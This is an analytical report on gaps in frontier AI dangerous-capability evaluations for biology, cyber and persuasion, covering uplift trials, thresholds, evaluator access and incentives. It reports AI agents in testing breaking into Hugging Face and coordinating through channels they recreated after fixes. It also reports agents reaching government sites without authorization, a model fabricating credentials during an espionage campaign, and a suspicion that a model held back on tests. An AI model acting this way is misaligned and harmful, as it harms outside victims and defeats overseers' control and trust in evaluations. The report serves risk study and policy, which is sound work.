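Even if every model performed at its full ability in every test, the results would still leave out much of what AI could do for an attacker. The table below shows which of the five classes of endpoint measure each of the eight contributions to harm. "Direct" means evaluators saw the model make the contribution, usually on a harmless substitute. "Proxy" means they measured something the contribution depends on. A dash means the system cards, institute reports and trials described above contain no clear example.

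| Contribution | Accuracy | Task success | Uplift trial | Time, cost or scale | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Direct: Virology Capabilities Test | — | Direct: UK AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols | Proxy: working days saved on Mythos 5.2 reports | Direct: red teaming of GPT-4 |
| Coaching | Proxy: TroubleshootingBench | — | Direct: eight-week laboratory trial | Direct: days needed to grow cells in that trial | Proxy: SecureBio's manual assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol |
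| Executing | Proxy: WMDP's cyber questions | Direct: The Last Ones | Proxy: Meta's hacking challenge | Direct: cost of solving Zero Energy | Direct: expert-led browser test of Astra |
| Designing (biology) | Proxy: Bio-Probe | Proxy: ranking altered AAV viruses | — | — | Proxy: two experts' verdict on threat ideas |
| Scaling | — | — | — | Proxy: Quantro Security's 2,183 exploits | — |
| Widening participation | — | — | Proxy: novices' success in the laboratory trial | — | — |
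| Concealing | — | Direct: evading DNA-order screening | — | — | Proxy: SecureBio's view of how practical the evasion is |
| Persuading | — | Proxy: simulated influence campaign | Direct: change of opinion after a conversation | — | — |

Informing, coaching and executing account for 13 of the 22 filled cells and eight of the ten direct measures. Another reader might sort a few cells differently, but the rows for scaling and for widening participation would still be nearly empty. The designing row covers only biology, because cyber tests of exploit writing measure designing and executing together.

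There are few measurements of persuasion, but one is a trial with thousands of participants. Some developers treat persuasion as a main risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, lists persuasion and manipulation among seven risk areas. The tests don't measure reach. CSIS points out that AI can produce propaganda in bulk, but political influence also requires an audience and access to the platforms where that audience is.

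### How many people could attempt an attack

An uplift trial cannot show how many more people would become able or willing to attempt an attack.

People's ability to cause harm depends on what they already have. CSIS describes this as a ladder leading up to a gate. The rungs are things such as expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A state or a trained biologist starts with many of the rungs in place, and AI can add some of the missing ones.

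Suppose a million people lack both the skill and the equipment for some project, while 20,000 have the equipment but lack the skill. A model that supplies the skill but not the equipment makes the project feasible only for the 20,000. To estimate how many people AI enables, researchers would have to count those who lack only what AI can supply, and no test of a model can provide that count.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by Peppin and colleagues, cites estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to create and release a biological weapon. The review treats this as a sign that the barriers remain high, but 30,000 is a worrying number if even a few of those people would want to release one.

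Willingness to attempt an attack is even harder to measure, and it may depend as much on what people believe about AI as on what AI can do. In the eight-week laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them. If potential attackers think the same, some who would otherwise have given up may try, even if the model does not improve their chances.

Researchers cannot invite people to consider an attack. They could instead offer a legal hacking contest to people with no security background, promise AI assistance to a random half, and count how many in each half enter. This would be only a proxy, since many people who enjoy a contest would never commit a crime.

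### More targets for the same attacker

The largest published numbers on cyberattacks are counts of software flaws. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used OpenAI's specialized security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI announced these figures when it launched the model for defenders.

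A count of flaws is a poor guide to the number of possible victims. One flaw in a widely used version of Linux may expose a huge number of computers, and a second flaw in that version may expose mostly the same ones. The 948 exploits would therefore not give an attacker 948 times as many targets as one exploit, but they would let the attacker switch to a new flaw each time defenders repaired one.

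An attacker's own attention may limit the scale of attacks. An operator who works 40 hours a week and must spend 20 hours supervising each attack can manage two a week. If a better model needs only half an hour of supervision per attack, the same operator can manage 80, even if the model costs the same to run.

Hours of human attention per target would therefore be a useful measure, and evaluators could record it fairly easily. They could give one person a model and a set of unrelated test networks, then count how many networks that person breaks into in a week.

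### Detection and attribution

SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening is the clearest published measure of concealment. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio says that the railfree version evaded a commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts. The model used a known approach that a malicious actor would find inconvenient.

The test covers only one automated check, but a supplier may also ask who the customer is and why the order makes sense. The rules are also unsettled. The US government published a screening framework in 2023, and CSIS reports that an updated version, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

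There is less evidence on whether a model can hide a cyberattack. УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* explains that UK AISI's Zero Energy range had no real users, cloud services or security team, so the test did not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have gone unnoticed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the range was probably better protected than many real company networks, but a network can have good technical protection and still have nobody watching it.

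To measure concealment, evaluators would need a security team that does not know when an attack will come. The evaluators could then report how often and how quickly the team notices the attack before the model reaches its goal. An AI defender, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, would be a cheaper but less realistic substitute.

None of the main system cards appears to measure attribution, which means working out who was behind an attack. In one case, this took a week. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 technical report. A criminal using someone else's servers might be much harder to trace.

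AI can also help investigators. CSIS notes that Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A fair test of concealment would therefore let both the attacker and the defenders use AI.

Developers publish many results on whether a model can hide its reasoning or actions from their own monitors. Those tests matter for keeping control of the model, but they provide little evidence of whether it can hide an intruder from a victim, because the victim cannot read the model's reasoning and has to rely on traces in the network.

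### Biological designs on a computer and in the laboratory

Tests of biological design had no settled thresholds for a long time, and OpenAI has now set provisional ones. Besides the AAV test described earlier, it judged Astra on three new tests that use unpublished laboratory data. OpenAI gives these results:

| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, better of two versions where both are given | Provisional threshold |
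|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered AAV viruses package their genetic material | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect SHP2, a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and a piece of bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | Not stated | 12.58 | 9.40 |

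The last score is a negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the mutations that appeared. Astra fell well short of the threshold. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over mutations, a model at the threshold would typically give those mutations about 24 times the probability that Astra did (e^(12.58 − 9.40)).

OpenAI says thresholds for the three new tests are difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. In these tests, models make predictions about existing proteins and viruses rather than design new ones. A model that predicts well could still help a designer choose among candidates.

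The evidence on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is mixed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and the two pandemic experts rated the model's ideas for new threats as weak. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognized the tests and held back. That is possible, but the testers also measured different things, and a model could easily improve at running a simulated experiment without having better ideas. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches its Critical threshold in biology.

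More direct evidence of design ability has been published as scientific research. In November 2026, OpenAI released a preprint on protein design, with laboratory tests by its partner Onava. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five medically important proteins and designed small new proteins to attach to them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets.

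Successes varied widely between targets, with one target accounting for 18 of the 35 and another for only one. The model wrote code that generated the shapes, but a specialized model proposed the sequences of building blocks, and others helped choose which designs to make. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had higher success rates, although such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and how they define binding.

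OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presents the work as a step towards new medicines and other useful proteins. It measures whether a new protein design works when somebody makes it. None of the tests OpenAI used to judge whether a model had reached Critical measures this.

Anthropic has published a similar result, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed proteins against 16 targets. The campaigns lasted 24 to 48 hours, with no human input into design decisions. Outside laboratories produced the proteins, and 15 of the targets gave usable measurements. Anthropic reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the targets. It considers 10% to 15% typical for the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. Adaptyv Bio, one of the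 laboratories, says it could produce 95% of the designs.

Claude's higher rate does not show that it is better at design, because the companies chose different targets and Claude used specialized design tools throughout, while OpenAI wanted to know how much its model could do without them. Anthropic's approach is closer to what an attacker would do, since an attacker has no reason to avoid useful tools.

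This kind of success rate roughly indicates how much laboratory work remains. If each design independently had a 10.9% chance of binding, a team would need to make about 26 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, or 10 designs if the chance were 27%.

Binding is only one property, and a dangerous pathogen would need several at once. If a design had to meet five independent requirements and had a 27% chance of meeting each, about one design in 700 would meet them all. These protein results therefore do not show that a model could design a pathogen, but they do show that developers can test design ability in a laboratory on a harmless task. A system card could report such a result against a threshold set in advance.

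### Hands-on skill, equipment and materials

Sceptics think most tests miss the hardest parts of making a biological weapon. They point to manual skill, which question sets cannot measure, and to infrastructure. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that making synthetic viruses takes well-equipped laboratories that are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed".

Making a weapon also involves repeated testing. A design that looks good on a computer may fail in the laboratory, and the attacker then has to find out why and try again. On this view, a model that improves the design removes only a lesser obstacle.

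Ho and Berg accept that tests hardly cover these obstacles. Anthropic's trial on planning to acquire a bioweapon may have covered how to get equipment, but planning to get equipment is very different from having it. They also report the reply from people who worry more about AI, that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories and an attacker may not need such good facilities. Ho and Berg are unsure how strong the sceptics' case is, and conclude that the danger is hard to rule out.

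The objection is strong for a novice working alone, because advice doesn't provide a laboratory, but much weaker for someone who already works in one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends analysing the whole chain, from the idea to the release, instead of only the model's knowledge of biology. That would help separate these cases, because an analyst would have to state which steps the attacker can already complete.

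Laboratory automation may reduce the need for manual skill. In a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 suggested changes to a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. According to OpenAI, these changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. In another project, with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reports that this reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

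That saving applied to a single protein. According to The Decoder, when the team tried twelve other proteins, a common detection method found only six of them, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the protocols. Automation also makes infrastructure more important, because an attacker would need access to an advanced facility, and the company that runs it can check its customers. The argument that attackers lack manual skill may therefore weaken sooner than the argument that they lack equipment.

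Physical requirements limit AI's contribution most clearly for nuclear weapons, since someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs uranium and centrifuges. Allison and Herzog (2025), cited by CSIS, argue that AI could still help states that already have nuclear scientists and industry. CSIS adds that AI might also make a secret programme harder to detect. A test of individual novices would miss both effects.

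Evaluators cannot measure how much a model helps someone acquire materials by testing the model alone, because the outcome depends on whether sellers check their customers and whether the police notice. A government could test those checks with and without AI assistance. The result would describe one country's controls at one time, so a developer could not simply reuse it in its next model's system card.

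### Projects that last for months and combine several tools

The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and RAND's planning exercise lasted seven. A serious attempt to make a weapon could take much longer, and a short trial may miss help that builds up slowly.

Suppose a project has 12 stages, each of which takes four weeks without AI and three weeks with it. After eight weeks, people without AI have finished two stages, and people with AI have finished two and part of a third. A trial that counted completed stages at that point would show no difference, although AI would shorten the whole project from 48 weeks to 36. Recording when people finish each stage would reveal the effect after the first stage.

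Long projects might also expose weaknesses that short tests miss. A model could forget why the team rejected an approach two months earlier, or repeat an early mistake in every later plan. The measured effect could therefore be larger or smaller in a longer trial.

Evaluators usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can combine several. An attacker might use a safeguarded model that is good at planning, and take the questions it refuses to an open-weight model. The first model's developer could then correctly report that the model gives little help with a dangerous task, even though it does most of the harmless-looking work around that task. The laboratory trial is a partial exception, since its participants could use models from three companies.

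Ho and Berg mention the argument that language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while biological design tools such as AlphaFold 3 have more effect on how severe the worst attacks could be. A language model that can operate those tools might have both effects.

SecureBio has begun to test this combination. Its ABLE test covers a protein-design project in which the model looks up structures, generates sequences and checks the designs. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any earlier model on every part it attempted, but the model refused to do the highest-level planning. The test therefore did not show how well it could plan the project, which is the part a person without expertise would most need help with.

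### Real incidents

Records of real attacks can show whether the tests miss something important. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also sometimes made up login details or labeled public information as secret.

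The record shows both executing and scaling. The number of human decisions is its most useful figure because it indicates how little attention the operators gave the work. The estimate of 80% to 90% is harder to interpret, because a few human decisions may matter more than thousands of automated steps, and because Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not necessarily everything else the group did.

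Threat reports more often count the operations that a company has stopped. OpenAI's October 2025 report, for example, counted more than 40 networks stopped since February 2024. Google's November 2025 report described experimental malware that used a language model to rewrite its own code, apparently to avoid detection. The tests hardly cover this kind of concealment. Neither the count nor the malware example shows how common such uses are or how much damage they do.

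The attack on Hugging Face involved no malicious user, but it shows what many agents can do together. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had coordinated through shared infrastructure weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but agents recreated the communication channel within days.

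A test of one agent, or of one agent directing a few dozen others, might not have predicted this. Hundreds of agents worked on the same attack, so the number of agents is a different measure of scale from the number of victims. Evaluators could study the effect of the number of agents by giving one agent, ten agents and a thousand agents the same total amount of computing power and comparing how far each gets.

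Reports of other incidents give fewer details. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI-based agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian health statistics portal and websites of US federal agencies. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The length of an outage is a measure of damage, and capability tests almost never report such measures. But nobody can say how much the AI contributed to the damage without knowing what it did in the attack.

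All these records include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish. Suppose there are 100 crude operations and 100 well-hidden ones, and defenders discover 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the hidden ones. Concealment will then appear in 10 of the 90 known cases, or 11%, although half of all the operations used it. If AI makes operations harder to detect, the number of known cases could fall while the real number rises.

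The gaps in measurement are probably largest for attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, because the developer has no record of what they asked. Coaching is also easy to miss, because questions about a failed experiment may look the same whether a student or someone with a dangerous plan asks them, and a project that fails without attracting attention may never be recorded in any statistics.

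## Why the gaps persist

The gaps persist partly because developers mostly test for what their safety frameworks list.

### Thresholds and the choice of tests

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible path to harm. That harm must be severe, impossible to cause with existing tools (such as those available in 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The capability must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.

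OpenAI tracks a capability only if someone knows how to measure its contribution to harm. This requirement can keep a gap open, because a developer has little reason to invent tests for something it does not track. OpenAI tries to avoid this by keeping a second list, its research categories, for capabilities that do not yet qualify but might later.

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, then removed it because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. According to passages that thezvi quotes, the November 2026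 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gave verdicts on biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement, the same three areas as in 2025.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation. A representative said the company had built new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a method that randomly assigns people to talk with an AI or to a baseline without one, then measures their attitudes and behaviour. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps the level but labels it exploratory and subject to substantial change.

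OpenAI and Google disagree about whether persuasion belongs in a framework for the most severe harms, and this affects which tests they run before a release. The difficulty of measuring persuasion cannot explain their disagreement, because both companies track biology, which is harder to test.

But thresholds explain much less about the gaps within biology and cyber, because they seem to determine the subject of a test more than the outcome it measures. OpenAI's High level for cyber covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI associates its High level for biology with more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups. The framework therefore already covers scaling and wider participation, yet the tests mostly measure whether a model can exploit a flaw or answer a question.

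Dangers that aren't listed in any framework get even less attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company may do more than it has promised.

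### Eight months and eighteen days

Automatic scoring makes question sets and agent tasks cheap to repeat. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A trial with enough participants to detect an effect costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but not for every model.

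OpenAI's framework builds this difference into its procedure. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with levels of concern set in advance. Wet-lab studies and expert red teaming are "deep dives", which OpenAI's internal safety group can request if it needs more evidence. If a model's automated test results stay below the levels of concern, the group may conclude without a deep dive that the model has not reached the threshold.

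The 2025 laboratory trial took about eight months from its start to publication. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra for automated tests on October 26, 2026, delivered its final report to OpenAI 18 days later, on November 13, and published its summary on December 2, 37 days after getting access. Those 37 days don't include the time SecureBio spent building the tests, which it had already done.

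The release schedule left no time for a laboratory trial. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio got access to it and 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Participants in the 2025 trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory. An eight-month trial that started on the day of GPT-6 Astra's release would produce results in May 2027.

Quick tests are also useful because their results can still change the product. A trial that reported in May would have been too late for this, but SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings after four days. With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA screening, while previous models tested the same way had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, so a user might have applied the same advice to the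 dangerous sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

Time and money are therefore good reasons not to run a laboratory trial with every release, but poor reasons to leave out measures that need almost no more of either. A cyber test already records how much computing the model used and how often it failed, so a developer could publish the cost per success without running anything new. Recording how many hours of supervision an attack needs would take more work, but far less than eight months.

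### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps if they had more time and information. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of access: access to the model itself, access to information about it, and the time available.

Evaluators' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the answers. Access to a helpful-only model is still black-box if that is all they can do. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal calculations or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they have full access to the internals, so they can look for abilities that no prompt has brought out.

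The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In more recent examples, evaluators had more time but still less than 20 business days. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, 15 of them weekdays.

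Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less of access to a model usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests, so they rely on tools they already have. An evaluator who wanted to test a model against a network with a live security team would therefore have to build the network before knowing which model would attack it.

Developers have reasons for restricting access. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator, and the probabilities a model assigns to its words can reveal details of its design. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and work on the company's premises.

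A less obvious drawback of a longer testing period is that the model may change while outsiders are testing it, so the results may describe a version that nobody releases. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 6, a week before its final report. An evaluator who had started a month earlier would have spent more time on versions that OpenAI later replaced.

Limited access explains why outsiders rarely test what developers leave out, but not why developers leave it out, since they have complete access to their own models. Developers also hold the usage records that might show how many people try to misuse a model. Outsiders cannot reconstruct those records by testing the model, no matter how long they have access.

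### Harms that nobody can stage

Some endpoints are impossible for anyone to measure. Nobody can release a pathogen to see how many people fall ill, or recruit a random sample of terrorists. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category partly because it believes nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

AI's effect on the whole population of possible attackers is especially hard to measure because there is no reliable baseline. Suppose serious biological attacks happen once a decade on average, and AI doubles the rate. The chance of seeing at least one attack in five years would rise from about 39% to 63%. Either five years without an attack or a single attack in that time would therefore be only weak evidence about whether AI had made a difference.

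Even an attack by someone who had used AI would not settle whether the AI's help was decisive. SecureBio expects that the first people to cause such harm with AI's help will be people who could almost have done it without AI. Investigators took years on the anthrax letters in the United States and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and they did not have to determine whether AI had made the difference.

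This is a strong reason for the lack of direct evidence on biological attacks, but it applies much less to cyber. Cyberattacks are frequent, and evaluators can lawfully attack a network they own and hire people to defend it. The lack of good measures of concealment and scale in cyber therefore needs another explanation.

### What developers can safely publish

A detailed report of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what its member companies think they should disclose about biological tests, and to whom:

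| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, participants' backgrounds, main results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, techniques for getting more out of the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private question sets |

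The tier can depend on the result. For instance, a company would normally name the model it tested, but might not if the test found a weakness that attackers could exploit.

These tiers justify some of the secrecy. The Forum puts the detailed methods of uplift studies in the second or third tier, which helps to explain why system cards include so little about how those studies were run. SecureBio also points out that the more closely a test matches a particular threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, which leaves fewer people able to check it.

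The risk of publishing hazardous information does not explain every omission, though. The Forum recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with details such as the name of the virus removed, yet none of the three 2025 reports assessed against the STREAM standard contained one. It also wants companies to publish their studies' limitations and human baselines, and it thinks publishing the baselines would probably not increase the risk.

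The evidence on prompts and tools is more mixed, because the Forum's experts disagreed about whether those details should be public. The Forum suggests that a company could at least say how many hours it spent trying to get the best performance from the model.

Companies may also withhold information for commercial reasons. The Forum lets them withhold some methods because they are proprietary, and OpenAI allows itself to redact results to protect either safety or intellectual property. Readers usually cannot tell which of these reasons explains a gap. Some experts cited by the Forum think a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because if the claim is true, the tests have found little that could help an attacker.

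### Commercial incentives

Developers have a reason not to test too thoroughly, because a finding of danger can bring stricter security and delay a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Each additional measure of danger adds another way to trigger that halt.

That motive is not evidence that anyone acted on it. SecureBio says it is easy to imagine a company suppressing a model's performance on a dangerous test while the underlying ability keeps growing, but does not claim that any company has done so.

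There is better evidence that companies lack protection against commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks earned no credit for internal audit, and that the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Several also judge their own risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry while each company stays in line with the rest.

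Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, even though this brought stricter requirements. In August 2026 it also paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. These decisions came after a serious security breach and under public scrutiny, so they do not show how the company would treat an awkward result that only its own staff had seen.

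Incentives probably affect testing most through the release schedule. In its framework, OpenAI treats more frequent releases as a change in its environment that requires faster tests, but the company sets its own release dates. Competition discourages companies from delaying releases, and a company that releases a model every few months will prefer tests that take days. Slow measurements can therefore go undone even if no one is hiding anything.

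### Rule-out tests and their limits

The best defence of present practice is that developers do not need to measure every contribution to harm. As long as a model fails an easy test of a necessary skill, a harder test would add little. Once the model passes, the developer can assume it is dangerous and work on safeguards instead of measuring exactly how dangerous it is. Google's framework follows the first half of this argument, since Google considers the risk acceptable if its assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels.

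This is a sensible way to use limited time. SecureBio called its finding about refusals the most consequential of its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, and another measurement of the model's knowledge of viruses would have been less useful.

The first half of the defence depends on a model that fails a test actually lacking the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case in which it did not. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may need less help of this kind. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that, for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at bringing out a model's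 abilities. This is realistic if the attackers are amateurs, but much less so if they work for a state.

How reliable a failed test has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one. Safeguards would then be worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeded 1 in 101, or about 1%. In the earlier example, failing a question set lowered that chance from 20% to about 2%, which is still too high to go without safeguards. Failing a second, independent test of the same quality would lower it to about 0.25%. But the two tests are not independent if the same weak prompt or deliberate underperformance affects both.

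The second half of the defence is less convincing for current models. GPT-6.2 Astra far outscores expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that test can no longer rule out dangerous knowledge of virology. OpenAI already treats the model as High for biology, as the defence recommends. The remaining decision is how strong the safeguards should be, and a pass on a question set does little to inform it. A safeguard that blocks many legitimate researchers is easier to justify if the model would make a novice ten times as likely to succeed than if it would raise the novice's chances by a tenth.

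Google faces the same problem with its "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous level. When a model reaches one, Google investigates. If Google decides the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may raise the threshold. Raising it can be reasonable, since a saturated test gives false alarms, but Google then needs better evidence than the test the model has just passed.

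Safeguards also do little for open-weight models. The developer of such a model has to know before release how much it would help an attacker, and rule-out tests no longer show this once the model passes them.

### The hierarchy of evidence and the case for harder tests

SecureBio responds to critics of inexpensive computer-based tests by ranking the kinds of evidence on AI and biological risk. Arguments from first principles are the weakest, followed by computer-based tests, then uplift trials in real laboratories, and finally actual attacks or near misses. Computer-based tests are worth running because they provide better evidence than argument alone and researchers can apply them to one model after another.

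SecureBio compares such tests to the cell experiments in drug development, which come between theory and human trials. A drug that works in cells still has to go through clinical trials before anyone may sell it, but a developer can release a model without an equivalent trial. SecureBio argues that society will have to act on less certain evidence than drug approval requires, because waiting for proof of danger could be catastrophic. This is a good argument for adding safeguards early, but not for treating a weak test as proof that a model is safe.

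SecureBio also says that people who dismiss cheap tests altogether are demanding evidence that the field cannot produce, given its costs and the pace of releases. The costs are real, but developers partly control the pace. A company could release a model to a small group first and wait for the results of a slower test before releasing it widely.

The argument for harder tests is that when a model passes an easy one, sceptics call the test too simple, evaluators build another, and the next model passes that too. Eventually a dangerous model could exist with no test that would convince anyone to act. Evaluators could instead decide what result would change people's minds, then design a test that could produce it. For example, they might give novices a budget and an empty room and ask them to make a harmless virus, some with AI and some without. The novices would have to find a protocol, buy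 the equipment and learn the techniques, so the test would include obstacles that a ready-made laboratory removes.

Such a trial would be expensive, and its result would soon be out of date. SecureBio suggests extending its usefulness by recording where the model helped participants and where it misled them, then writing cheap tests of those points. In the 2025 trial, for example, models often supplied the wrong DNA sequences. Evaluators could check whether each new model still makes that mistake without running another laboratory trial. A few good trials could then support many tests, though a new model might also help people in ways the earlier trials didn't reveal.

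The organizers would also have to agree in advance on what each result would mean. If many people succeeded with AI and few without it, the case for restricting the model would be strong. If both groups often succeeded, the result would be alarming, but restricting the model would do little to reduce the danger.
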